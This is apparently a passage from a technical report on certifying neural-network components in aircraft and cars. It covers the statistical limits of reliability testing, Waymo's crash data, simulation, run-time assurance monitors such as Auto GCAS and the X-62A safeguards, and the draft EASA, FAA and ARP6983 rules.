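Testing cannot establish very low failure rates for conventional software either. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, modeled a program as receiving a stream of inputs, each with the same small chance of exposing a fault. The fault is there from the start, but the time until an input exposes it is random, so the formula for random failures still applies. For a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour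 flight, they calculated that a single copy would run for more than 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

They also examined several ways to shorten the test, such as fixing faults as they are found and extrapolating the improvement. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second.

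Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, a system that runs once per second has about a one-in-100-million chance of failing in an hour. If the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, the chance could be as high as one in a hundred. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testing whether shared failures are rare enough takes about as long as testing the complete system. The two-network sign reader designed by Dmitriev and colleagues has the same problem.

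Tests can also run faster than real time, but this helps mostly with slow systems. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input per day could be tested to the one-in-a-billion level in 1.3 years if each test input took a tenth of a second. Flight controls process at least ten inputs per second, so testers can save little time by removing the waits between inputs.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief and revises it as evidence arrives. If the observer starts with no opinion and sees *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of a further *t* hours without one is:

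*R*(*t*) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the result is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. An assessor with only 1,000 hours of testing can conclude that a program will probably run for a million hours without failing only if they already believed almost as much before the testing.

Littlewood and Strigini also looked at test records from a command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. Common faults appear early, and each remaining fault takes longer to find and improves the program less when fixed.

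A very strict target can be reasonable even if nobody can test it. If a system fails catastrophically once in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of such a failure in 30 years of service, and each aircraft has many systems that could cause one. It is hard to show that a program meets such a target, so a predecessor of DO-178C set no failure rate for software, on the grounds that "currently available methods do not yield results in which confidence can be placed". Aviation relies on evidence about the development process instead.

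In Littlewood and Strigini's view, that evidence is insufficient for such extreme rates. They describe an alternative in draft guidance for the British nuclear industry, which never credited safety-critical software with a failure probability below one in 10,000 demands and relied on separate safety mechanisms for any further reduction in risk. About 30,000 failure-free demands would support the one-in-10,000 figure at 95% confidence. Running that many tests is feasible for a shutdown system, because testers can trigger it repeatedly.

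### What a learned component loses

The Bayesian approach shows why the loss of process evidence is a greater problem for a learned component. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, an assessor's prior belief is treated as failure-free hours credited before testing begins. Suppose that reviews, traceability and experience with similar programs lead the assessor to credit a conventional steering function with 95,000 hours. If ten aircraft then fly it for a year without failure, adding 5,000 hours between them, the total is 100,000 hours, and the function has an even chance of lasting another 100,000.

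For a network, traceability stops at the weights, and there is no long record of similar approved components. If the assessor credits the network with only 5,000 hours, the same ten aircraft need 19 years to reach the same total. Learning assurance is meant to increase the initial credit, but nobody yet knows by how many hours.

The credits in this example are invented, and conventional software may deserve less credit than its developers expect. If a development method has succeeded in all ten of its previous projects, an observer who started with no opinion should put the chance of an eleventh success at 11 in 12. That leaves a 1 in 12 chance of missing the target, which is far too high for a catastrophic hazard. The case for conventional software is stronger than the case for deep learning, but it isn't statistical proof of a failure rate of one in a billion hours.

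### What 270 million driverless miles show

Companies can gather evidence faster for cars than for aircraft because they can run many cars on ordinary trips. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* applied the failure-free formula to road deaths. The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that autonomous cars had a death rate no higher than that would require 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

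Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take much longer because it requires observing about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles could support a claim about the injury rate. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it might be impossible to measure safety accurately until a great many driverless cars were on the roads.

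By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. It compares its crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
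| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that federal rules require and include crashes that other drivers caused. The human figures come from police reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties. Analysts leave out freeways and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human injury-crash rate because, by a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, Waymo's injury-crash rate would still be about three quarters lower than the human rate.

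Crash rates also depend on whether analysts count crashes or the vehicles involved in them. When two human drivers collide, both cars belong to the human group, but a Waymo car usually collides with a car from outside its fleet. Dividing the number of human crashes by total human mileage would count two cars' miles but only one crash, which would make human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo avoids this by counting each vehicle involved.

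The evidence on injuries is strong. The rates imply about 180 injury crashes, compared with more than 1,000 expected for human drivers, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

For serious injuries and deaths together, the reduction corresponds to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The difference is still convincing, but the exact size of the reduction is uncertain because a true average from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes could plausibly produce a count of three.

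Waymo says that it has too few miles to reach a statistical conclusion about deaths alone. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. Even with no deaths, Waymo would therefore only just approach 95% confidence that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers, and after a single death it would need many more miles.

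The comparison has other limits. It covers only surface streets, so it provides no evidence about the freeways that California barred the cars from in November 2026. None of the five areas gets much snow. Crashes are more frequent late at night, but the analysts cannot adjust for time of day because they lack hourly mileage for human drivers. They also leave out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if its behaviour may have contributed, because police data omit vehicles that made no contact.

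The human group also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Comparing Waymo with this group is the right way to decide whether it improves on current traffic, but an alert driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo does its own analysis, using methods from peer-reviewed papers that its staff helped write, and publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculations.

Waymo uses a separate argument and other tests, not these figures, to decide before release whether new software is ready. The road record can later show whether such decisions were sound, but by then people may already have encountered a faulty version.

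### What simulation can add

Simulators can provide more hours of operation than any fleet could fly. A thousand computers running in real time would complete 300,000 simulated hours in less than two weeks, but three billion hours would take them about 340 years.

Testers can also concentrate on rare conditions. Suppose that rain at dusk makes up 1% of taxiing and that 50 of 10,000 simulated runs in those conditions fail. The failure rate there is 0.5%, which adds 0.005 percentage points to the overall rate. Sampling all conditions at random would take about a million runs to find the same 50 failures. The calculation depends on knowing how often rain and dusk coincide in service, which is harder to estimate for a new route or in wartime.

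Waymo's road record is too short to study deaths, so it used simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about crashes that people cause, but it cannot reveal crashes that only a driverless car would cause, such as Cruise's car pulling over with a pedestrian underneath it.

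An assessor will want evidence that the simulator resembles reality. For TaxiNet, testers could repeat real taxi runs in the simulator with the same starting position, weather and time of day. They would compare the network's distance and heading errors in each pair of runs, as well as whether each run passed, since two runs can both pass for different reasons. They should then try to reproduce some of the simulated failures on a real runway. If the developers also trained the network on images from that simulator, it may do better there than outdoors, so the comparison needs real images not used in training.

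The failure-free formula also applies to comparisons between simulated and real runs. Suppose 300 runs pass both in the simulator and on the runway. At 95% confidence, up to 1% of runs that pass in the simulator could still fail on the runway. Only more real runs can lower that limit, even if a billion more simulated runs are added. Simulation is therefore better for finding failures and comparing designs than for showing that the failure rate in service is very low.

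### When the software or the surroundings change

Failure-free operation is evidence about one version of a system in one set of conditions. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no upper limit on how much worse that fault could be. They see no statistical way to gain confidence in the repair except to run the changed program for a long time. They also found no way to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another.

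Waymo combines all its software versions in its published statistics because separate results would be less certain. According to Waymo (2026), its total was just over 220 million miles at the end of March, so it added about 50 million in three months. If it released new software every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles. Human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes over that distance, enough for a useful comparison, but only about 0.2 deaths. Waymo would replace each version long before anyone could measure its death rate.

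New cities raise a similar problem. In October 2026, Waymo (2026) opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, none of which is among the five areas in the safety data. Of those five, San Francisco had 90% fewer injury crashes than the human rate, but Los Angeles had 65% fewer. Injury crashes in Tampa seem likely to be below the human rate too, but the earlier record is a poor guide to how far below.

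Bayesian methods let an assessor count part of the old evidence instead of starting again from zero. For example, the assessor might treat 200,000 hours on the previous version as 100,000 on the new one, which would then need 200,000 more to reach the 300,000-hour target. But the assessor has to justify the discount, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of how similar two programs are.

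Even after a long failure-free record, a small doubt about the update can considerably raise the estimated chance of failure. After 300,000 failure-free hours, the formula for an observer with no earlier opinion gives a 0.33% chance of failure in the next 1,000 hours. Suppose there is a 1% chance that retraining has damaged the network, and that a damaged network has a 50% chance of failing within 1,000 hours. The overall chance of failure rises to about 0.83%, two and a half times as high.

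When engineers change a line of conventional software, they can retest the functions it affects to reduce doubt about whether the old evidence still applies. Retraining a neural network may affect every part of it, leaving no part to which the old evidence still fully applies.

### A combat aircraft has fewer chances to learn

Waymo's 50 million miles in three months amount to about two million hours of driving at the 25 mph that Kalra and Paddock assumed. Ten combat aircraft flying 500 hours a year each would take 400 years to fly that many hours. Waymo's cars also carry paying passengers while the company gathers evidence, whereas a military test programme has to pay for every flight hour.

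Conditions also differ more between testing and use. Peacetime flights can provide evidence about landing, navigation and formation flying, which change little in war, but much less about recognising targets that an enemy has disguised. An assessor should therefore count peacetime hours separately for each function instead of crediting them to the whole aircraft.

Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because commanders weigh the danger from faults against the danger from the enemy. Lower requirements make testing easier, but wartime evidence still accumulates slowly. If an autonomous aircraft completed its first 100 combat missions without an unintended engagement, the formula would only support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the probability of one is below about 3% per mission.

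## Limiting what an unproved network can do

When neither proof nor operating hours can show that a network is safe, engineers can surround it with simpler software that takes over before a mistake causes harm. They call this run-time assurance. Most of the safety argument then rests on this software.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the parts. On the taxiing aircraft they would work in this order, many times a minute:

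1. The learned controller proposes a steering command.
2. A monitor with its own sensors works out whether the backup could still keep the aircraft safe if the command went through.
3. If it could, a switch passes the command on unchanged.
4. If it could not, the switch sends the backup's command instead, which here means braking.
5. The backup keeps control until the aircraft meets a release condition, such as a standstill and a pilot's reset.

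The system must switch to the backup early enough to keep the aircraft from breaking a limit. A car two feet from a wall at 100 mph has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. Engineers therefore look for a smaller set of states within the limits, those from which the backup can still prevent a violation. If the switch always happens before the aircraft leaves this set, the aircraft stays safe whatever the network outputs.

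Engineers can calculate in advance the set of states from which the backup can keep the vehicle safe, but this is very hard for a complex aircraft. Alternatively, the monitor can run a simulation on board several times a second to predict how the vehicle would move over the next few seconds under the backup's control. It checks that the vehicle would break no limit on the way and would end in a state it can hold indefinitely, such as a standstill or, for an aeroplane, a circle in clear air. Small measurement errors affect the prediction more the further ahead it extends.

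### How late detection uses up the margin

Suppose the Caravan taxis at 5 m/s towards a baggage cart on the centreline, and a laser rangefinder measures the distance. Its stopping distance, *d*, now has to include the ground it covers during the delay, *t*, between the measurement and the brakes taking hold. With speed *v* and deceleration *a*, the total is:

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / (2*a*)

With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 2.5 m/s², the aircraft covers 2.5 m before it starts to slow and 5 m while braking, so the monitor must act when the cart is 7.5 m away. The table shows what happens if engineers set the trigger at 7.5 m and the real delay is longer.

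| Real delay | Distance left when braking starts | Speed on reaching the cart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 5 m | Stops just short |
| 0.75 s | 3.75 m | 2.5 m/s |
| 1 s | 2.5 m | 3.5 m/s |
| 1.5 s | None | 5 m/s |

One extra second of delay leaves no distance for braking. A camera that takes one picture per second, like the one in the simulated Caravan, could cause that delay by itself if the cart came into view just after it took a picture.

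A monitor that allows for a delay of 1.5 seconds and a wet surface with half the grip would have to act 17.5 m from the cart. On a dry day with the usual delay, it would stop the aircraft 10 m short of the cart. That is harmless here, but on a busy taxiway a monitor with such wide margins would keep interrupting traffic.

The limit a monitor can enforce depends on the same arithmetic. If the aircraft points 5° away from the centreline and the delay is 1.5 seconds, it drifts 0.65 m sideways before the brakes take hold and another 0.44 m while stopping. To keep it within Boeing's 1.5 m limit, the monitor would have to act when the aircraft was only 0.41 m off the line. A monitor whose position estimate can be half a metre wrong cannot guarantee that. It can easily keep the aircraft on a runway 30 m wide, which is a weaker requirement but enough to prevent an excursion.

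Cofer's team built a system of this kind around its taxiing network. One monitor tracked the aircraft by satellite navigation, a second found the centreline with conventional image processing, and a third used inertial sensors when the other two were unavailable. Software selected the most reliable estimate and ordered the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives both the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft stops on the runway less often. The monitors intervened in time when tested with the network trained only on morning images, and with another trained only on afternoon images that had to taxi at noon.

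Cofer also asks whether engineers can make the monitor and backup simpler to verify than the network. In this demonstration they could, but largely because satellite navigation gave the aircraft's position. A signal good enough for checking the network's steering may also be good enough to steer the aircraft without the network. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues advise against run-time assurance where a simple controller would meet the requirements, because the extra parts add cost and can themselves fail. The network is worth having only if it does something the monitor cannot, such as keeping the aircraft closer to the line.

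### From Simplex to fighter aircraft

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998 as a way to upgrade control software while it was running. Lui Sha applied it to aircraft in 2001 and described it as "using simplicity to control complexity". A better but less trusted controller ran the system, and a proven one was ready to take over.

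The standards body ASTM codified run-time assurance in F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered only uncrewed aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers aircraft systems in general and presents run-time assurance as an alternative to the usual evidence about how developers designed and checked a function.

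As Nagarajan and colleagues explain, F3269 requires the applicant to list every condition in which the untrusted function is meant to work. Each condition needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the applicant must develop it or prohibit operation in that condition. If TaxiNet's monitor depended on satellite navigation, for example, taxiing would be prohibited wherever buildings blocked the signal, unless another monitor could take over.

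Fighter aircraft already carry a run-time assurance system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in which the pilot takes the place of the untrusted controller. Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The pilot can override the system.

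In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. An older count, in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is 12 pilots and 11 F-16s.

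The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. A pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off, leaving them without its protection. To find out how late the system could act, engineers had test pilots dive at the ground and pull out when they felt they had to. Based on the results, they decided that a recovery does not count as a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

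The student's F-16 was losing more than 900 feet of height per second, so it would descend at least 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds. An unexpected one-second delay would have used up two thirds of that time.

### Bounding learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force modified to test experimental flight controls. In DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, learned controllers flew it in mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024). Over those flights, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*).

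*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways the aircraft limits an experimental controller. It restricts experiments to a small part of the speeds and manoeuvres that an F-16 can manage, which leaves room for a safety pilot on board to recover. If the controller crosses any of a set of limits, automatic trips disconnect it and restore normal F-16 handling. The safety pilot can also take over at any time.

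This arrangement made the frequent changes possible. AFRL reports that its team could fly a learned controller, update it with data from the flight and fly it again within hours without raising airworthiness problems. The team could not have worked nearly that fast if it had needed to verify each new version to the standard of a flight-control program.

Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart. But the flights are weak evidence about the controllers. Even if all 21 had been dogfights with the same software, a clean record would show, at 95% confidence, only that a pilot would need to intervene in fewer than about 13% of flights. Kohler does not say how often the automatic trips disconnected the AI.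 The programme demonstrated a safe way to test learned controllers with a pilot on board, but approving one to fly without a pilot would take much more evidence.

A later experiment on the same aircraft tested the limiting software directly. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) replaced the abrupt switch with a gradual one. Far from any limit, the pilot's command passes through unchanged. As the aircraft approaches a limit, the software mixes in more of the backup manoeuvre, until the backup has full control at the limit. Over five flights and 14 test scenarios, a human pilot tried to exceed limits on g-force, altitude and position, and the software kept the aircraft within every limit. This was a demanding test, but a learned controller might issue combinations of commands that a person would not try.

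### Safety nets for a collision-avoidance network

In a few cases, engineers can find every mistake a network makes and correct each one in advance. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, August 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), did this for two simplified, open-source relatives of the ACAS X collision-avoidance family. HCAS advises turns, and VCAS advises climbs and descents.

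As with ACAS Xu, the networks reproduce a table of the correct advice at every point on a grid of distances, angles, heights and speeds. After training the networks, the researchers ran every grid point through them and stored the correct advice wherever they were wrong in a small extra table, the safety net. In use, the software rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point and looks in the safety net first. If the point is not there, the software uses the network's answer, which must be right. Because the aim was to memorise a known table, the researchers could train and test on the same data, which would be a serious error with runway images.

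| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and safety net | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Size of a plain list, one byte per point | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

The combined system gives the table's advice at every grid point, however poor the network is. A worse network only needs a larger safety net. Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies several of EASA's learning-assurance objectives outright, including the one on how well a network handles new data, because no input on the grid is new.

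The memory saving is less convincing. The study compares its results with the 4 GiB or more that a full ACAS X table needs, but the full system covers far more situations. The last row of the table gives a simpler comparison, a plain list that uses one byte per advisory. Because the software rounds to the nearest grid point and needs only the best advisory, this list would behave identically and take up less space than either safety net. The researchers estimate that tighter storage would shrink the VCAS version to about 20 MiB, which is smaller than the list. The method may save memory on a production system, where they expect up to 1.2 billion states for each part of the lookup table, but they have not built one.

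The guarantee also covers only the points on the table's grid. HCAS has 41 values for the intruder's bearing, about 9° apart, so rounding to the nearest one can shift the bearing by up to 4.5°. The original software interpolated between points instead. HCAS also assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second. If the table contains bad advice, the safety net reproduces it.

No safety net could cover TaxiNet. Even the small version takes 128 brightness values with 256 possible levels each, which makes about 10³⁰⁸ possible images, and nobody has a table of correct answers for them.

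### What a monitor cannot check

Auto GCAS works because terrain is fixed and mapped. A monitor can similarly check altitude, speed or position against a fixed limit. It usually cannot check whether a camera has missed a person, because "road clear" is a normal output and the car's speed and position may also be normal until the car hits someone.

A system can check the network's output only against other information about the scene. The Tempe car had an independent emergency braking system that might have provided such a check, but Uber had disabled it. A second detector helps most when it uses a different sensor and a simple rule, such as braking for any solid object ahead. If it has to recognise people in images, it will probably be a neural network too, and the developers then have to assure that network instead.

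A simple rule also raises more false alarms, and a false switch can itself be dangerous. Braking hard for a plastic bag on a freeway risks a collision from behind, and an aircraft that stops on a runway may be in the path of one about to land. A monitor that checks once per second and wrongly intervenes in one check in a million causes a false switch about every 278 hours. If each false switch could have a major effect, the civil target would allow only one in 100,000 hours, or one in 360 million checks.

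Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues examined a planned test in which a network would fly an aircraft into formation with another. Their method considers four ways a command can be unsafe: it comes in the wrong situation, doesn't come when needed, comes too early or too late, or lasts too long or not long enough. The backup's commands can be unsafe in the same four ways. For example, Cruise's car pulled over in the wrong situation, and an aircraft still hits the ground if the backup stops pulling it out of a dive too soon.

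Some phases of a mission have no safe backup. Auto GCAS must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could cause an accident. A pilot takes responsibility then, but an uncrewed aircraft has no pilot. Under the coverage rule in F3269, the applicant would have to find another backup or not operate during those phases, and a commander may be unable to accept that restriction. Jamming can also deprive a monitor of information. Auto GCAS, for example, relies on GPS as well as its terrain map, according to AFRL.

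### Which assurance level moves

Under F3269, the monitor, the switch and the backup take on the assurance level of the function they protect. For TaxiNet's steering, all three would need level C, and so would the data they depend on. People write this software, so they can use requirements, traceability and structural coverage in the usual way.

Developers still have to show that the monitor checks the right property and that its code does so correctly. NASA uses a tool called Copilot to generate monitors for experimental drones and rovers. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that proves whether Copilot's generated code matches the monitor's specification. The program took just under a year to build and found several bugs in Copilot, including one where the generated code gave the sign of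 zero as 1 when the specification gave it as 0. Such a bug, which is unrelated to machine learning, could make a monitor act at the wrong moment.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues say that run-time assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it, so the network still needs scrutiny. Developers must show that the network cannot corrupt the monitor's data or delay its calculations, for example by overloading a shared processor. They must also show that the backup seldom has to take over, because it could fail each time it does.

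Suppose tests show that TaxiNet's monitor and brakes fail at most once in 10,000 demands. To stay within one excursion per 100,000 hours, the network can then trigger them up to once every ten hours. About 30 hours of operation without a trigger would support that rate at 95% confidence, whereas a network with no monitor would need 300,000 failure-free hours. Showing that the monitor and brakes are that reliable would still take about 30,000 failure-free demands, but testers can trigger these one after another, as they can for a nuclear shutdown system.

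The saving depends on the monitor being no more likely to fail when the network fails than at other times. A low sun that blinds the network's camera may also blind a vision-based monitor. Testers therefore have to trigger the backup in the conditions that make the network fail, which are the conditions developers of a learned component find hardest to list.

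## Presenting the case to civil, road and military authorities

Even if TaxiNet's developers can present labelled images for every condition on their list, simulator results, a proof about the loop, and a verified monitor that can stop the aircraft, someone with legal power must still accept this evidence. For a civil aircraft, an independent authority decides before the aircraft carries passengers. For a car in the United States, the manufacturer decides, and the regulator can step in afterwards. For a military aircraft, the service that wants to fly it decides.

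### What a civil applicant would file

In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators in September 2026, EASA (2026) described four levels of AI. Level 0 systems gather and analyse information with no link to a decision. Level 1 systems assist a person, level 2 systems act under a person's oversight, and level 3 systems operate with little or no real-time human intervention.

TaxiNet's AI level depends on how it is used. If the network only displayed the aircraft's distance from the centreline, it would be at level 1. If it steered while a pilot watched, it would be at level 2, and if it steered an aircraft with nobody on board, it could be at level 3. These levels are separate from assurance levels A to E, which depend on the worst harm a failure could cause. A display at AI level 1 could still need assurance level C if pilots relied on it in fog.

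EASA also suggested questions that an authority could ask before it discusses how to approve a system. The table applies them to TaxiNet.

| EASA's topic | What TaxiNet's developers could file | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Intended function and context | Keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the centreline, by day, on named runways, at up to 10 knots | Conditions that nobody has listed |
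| Safety impact | A hazard analysis with the class "major"; simulator runs in normal and abnormal conditions | A measured failure rate, which would take 300,000 failure-free flight hours |
| AI assurance | The origin of each image, label checks, separate results for each condition | A link from each requirement to the weights |
| Human role | Procedures and training for a pilot who takes over | Tests of how soon a bored pilot notices a slow drift |
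| Monitoring in service | A record of every time the monitor stops the aircraft | A way to find errors that do not trigger the monitor |
| The authority's access | The network, the test images and a simulator that the authority can run | Staff who can judge them |

EASA warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether that person can realistically perform the expected role in abnormal operations. Uber's operator in Tempe had a role that looked adequate on paper. Access to the developer's data also matters more than it does for conventional software, because an authority that lacked the training images, as the Berkeley team that tested TaxiNet did, could find failures but could not judge whether the data covered the operational design domain.

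The developers' own tools may need approval too. If they use a second neural network to label runway images and a person checks every label, EASA would not necessarily require them to qualify that network (show that its output is dependable). Without those checks, they would have to qualify it to a standard that matches the risk. Automatic labelling therefore saves less money than it seems to, because the developers have to pay for either the checking or the qualification.

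### Rules still in draft

EASA has begun to turn its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a draft for public comment, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA says the draft contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law, so the Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply to aircraft through aviation rules.

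The draft is general, and EASA still has to adapt the rules for each part of aviation. The draft's terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that EASA intends to amend, from aircraft design to air traffic controller licensing and baggage handling. TaxiNet alone would involve the rules on initial airworthiness, continuing airworthiness and air operations. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. EASA's September paper does not include this second proposal in its list of recent work.

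In June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper and took comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The terms of reference, however, base the rulemaking on Issue 02, which covers only levels 1 and 2. A TaxiNet that steers under a pilot's supervision is therefore within the scope of the rules in preparation, but one for pilotless aircraft has only draft guidance.

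The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance creates no new requirements. In it, the FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which developers freeze before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service, and favours starting with low-risk uses and relying on industry standards. An American applicant would have to agree with the FAA, project by project, on what evidence could substitute for the parts of DO-178C that a network cannot meet. This is legally possible because the FAA accepts alternatives to DO-178C, but the applicant cannot know the cost of approval until the negotiation ends.

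### The standard that has not appeared

Both authorities are waiting for a document that would do for learned components roughly what DO-178C does for conventional software. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, formed in 2019, is writing it as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

SAE International and EUROCAE's August 2025 presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave June 2026 as the target for publishing the standard. By then, SAE's first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and a second was due in March 2026. The standard missed the June target. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a committee meeting on 7 December and a new target of 31 December. The committee had planned a companion report on use cases for the second quarter of 2026, but it is now due at the end of June 2027.

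The first edition covers a narrow set of systems:

- The network must learn from labelled examples, not by trial and error.
- It must stop learning before it enters service.
- The function must need assurance level C or lower.
- Developers must deal with information security and human factors under other documents.

The standard only just covers TaxiNet's steering function, which would start at level C at taxiing speed. If Boeing wanted the network to steer during the landing roll, at more than 30 knots, leaving the runway would be at least hazardous. The function would then need level B, and the standard would not apply, even if the network and its training data were unchanged.

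The draft defines a machine learning constituent as one or more models and the data processing they need to run. In TaxiNet, the constituent would include the network and the software that prepares each picture. The steering formula and the monitor would stay outside, and the developers could handle them under DO-178C. With this boundary, the developers don't have to redo the whole aircraft's safety process. The boundary also makes picture preparation part of the learned function, which is sensible because an error there can corrupt the network's output as badly as a wrong weight can.

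Inside the boundary, the committee takes a performance-based approach, describing safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A conventional steering formula must return 0.07 whenever that is the expected test result, but a network might pass if its distance estimate is within half a metre in 99.9% of the test images, provided the safety analysis shows that the remaining errors are tolerable. The committee says that a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, but it allows a qualified model to have open problem reports, which are records of known defects. TaxiNet's afternoon wandering could therefore be an acceptable error, an open problem or a reason for refusal, depending on the threshold that the applicant and the authority had agreed. In a real application, they would probably argue mostly about that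 threshold.

None of these documents names a learned function that an authority has approved for a certified aircraft. Luettig and colleagues found no AI of any kind in commercial aircraft in 2024, and two years later EASA wrote that industry was exploring its use to assist aircrew. The sign reader's own developers made the assessment that it reached level D. TaxiNet's developers therefore have no approved case to point to, at level C or any other level.

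### Self-certification and type approval on the road

If the developers put a similar network in a car to read lane markings and steer, they would file no safety evidence with the US federal government before selling the car. Under a 1966 law, the manufacturer certifies that its cars meet federal safety standards. Those standards cover parts such as brakes, lights and seat belts but contain no test of how well a network follows a lane in rain. NHTSA buys and tests some cars, investigates defects and can force a recall. The states decide who may run driverless cars on their roads, so California could bar Waymo from its freeways.

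In Europe the manufacturer must first get type approval from a national authority, such as Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority, which examines the design documents and arranges tests on a sample car. Once the authority approves the type, the manufacturer can sell identical cars throughout the European Union.

Many of the technical requirements come from United Nations vehicle regulations, which European and Japanese authorities apply. UN Regulation 157, from 2020, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways while the driver looks away. In December 2021 the German authority approved Drive Pilot under it, a Mercedes system that at first worked only in traffic slower than 60 km/h. Camera systems of this kind generally use neural networks, so Drive Pilot is a better precedent for an approved learned function than anything in civil aviation. But the authority approved the car's behaviour,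 with the driver as a fallback, and did not assign an assurance level to the network.

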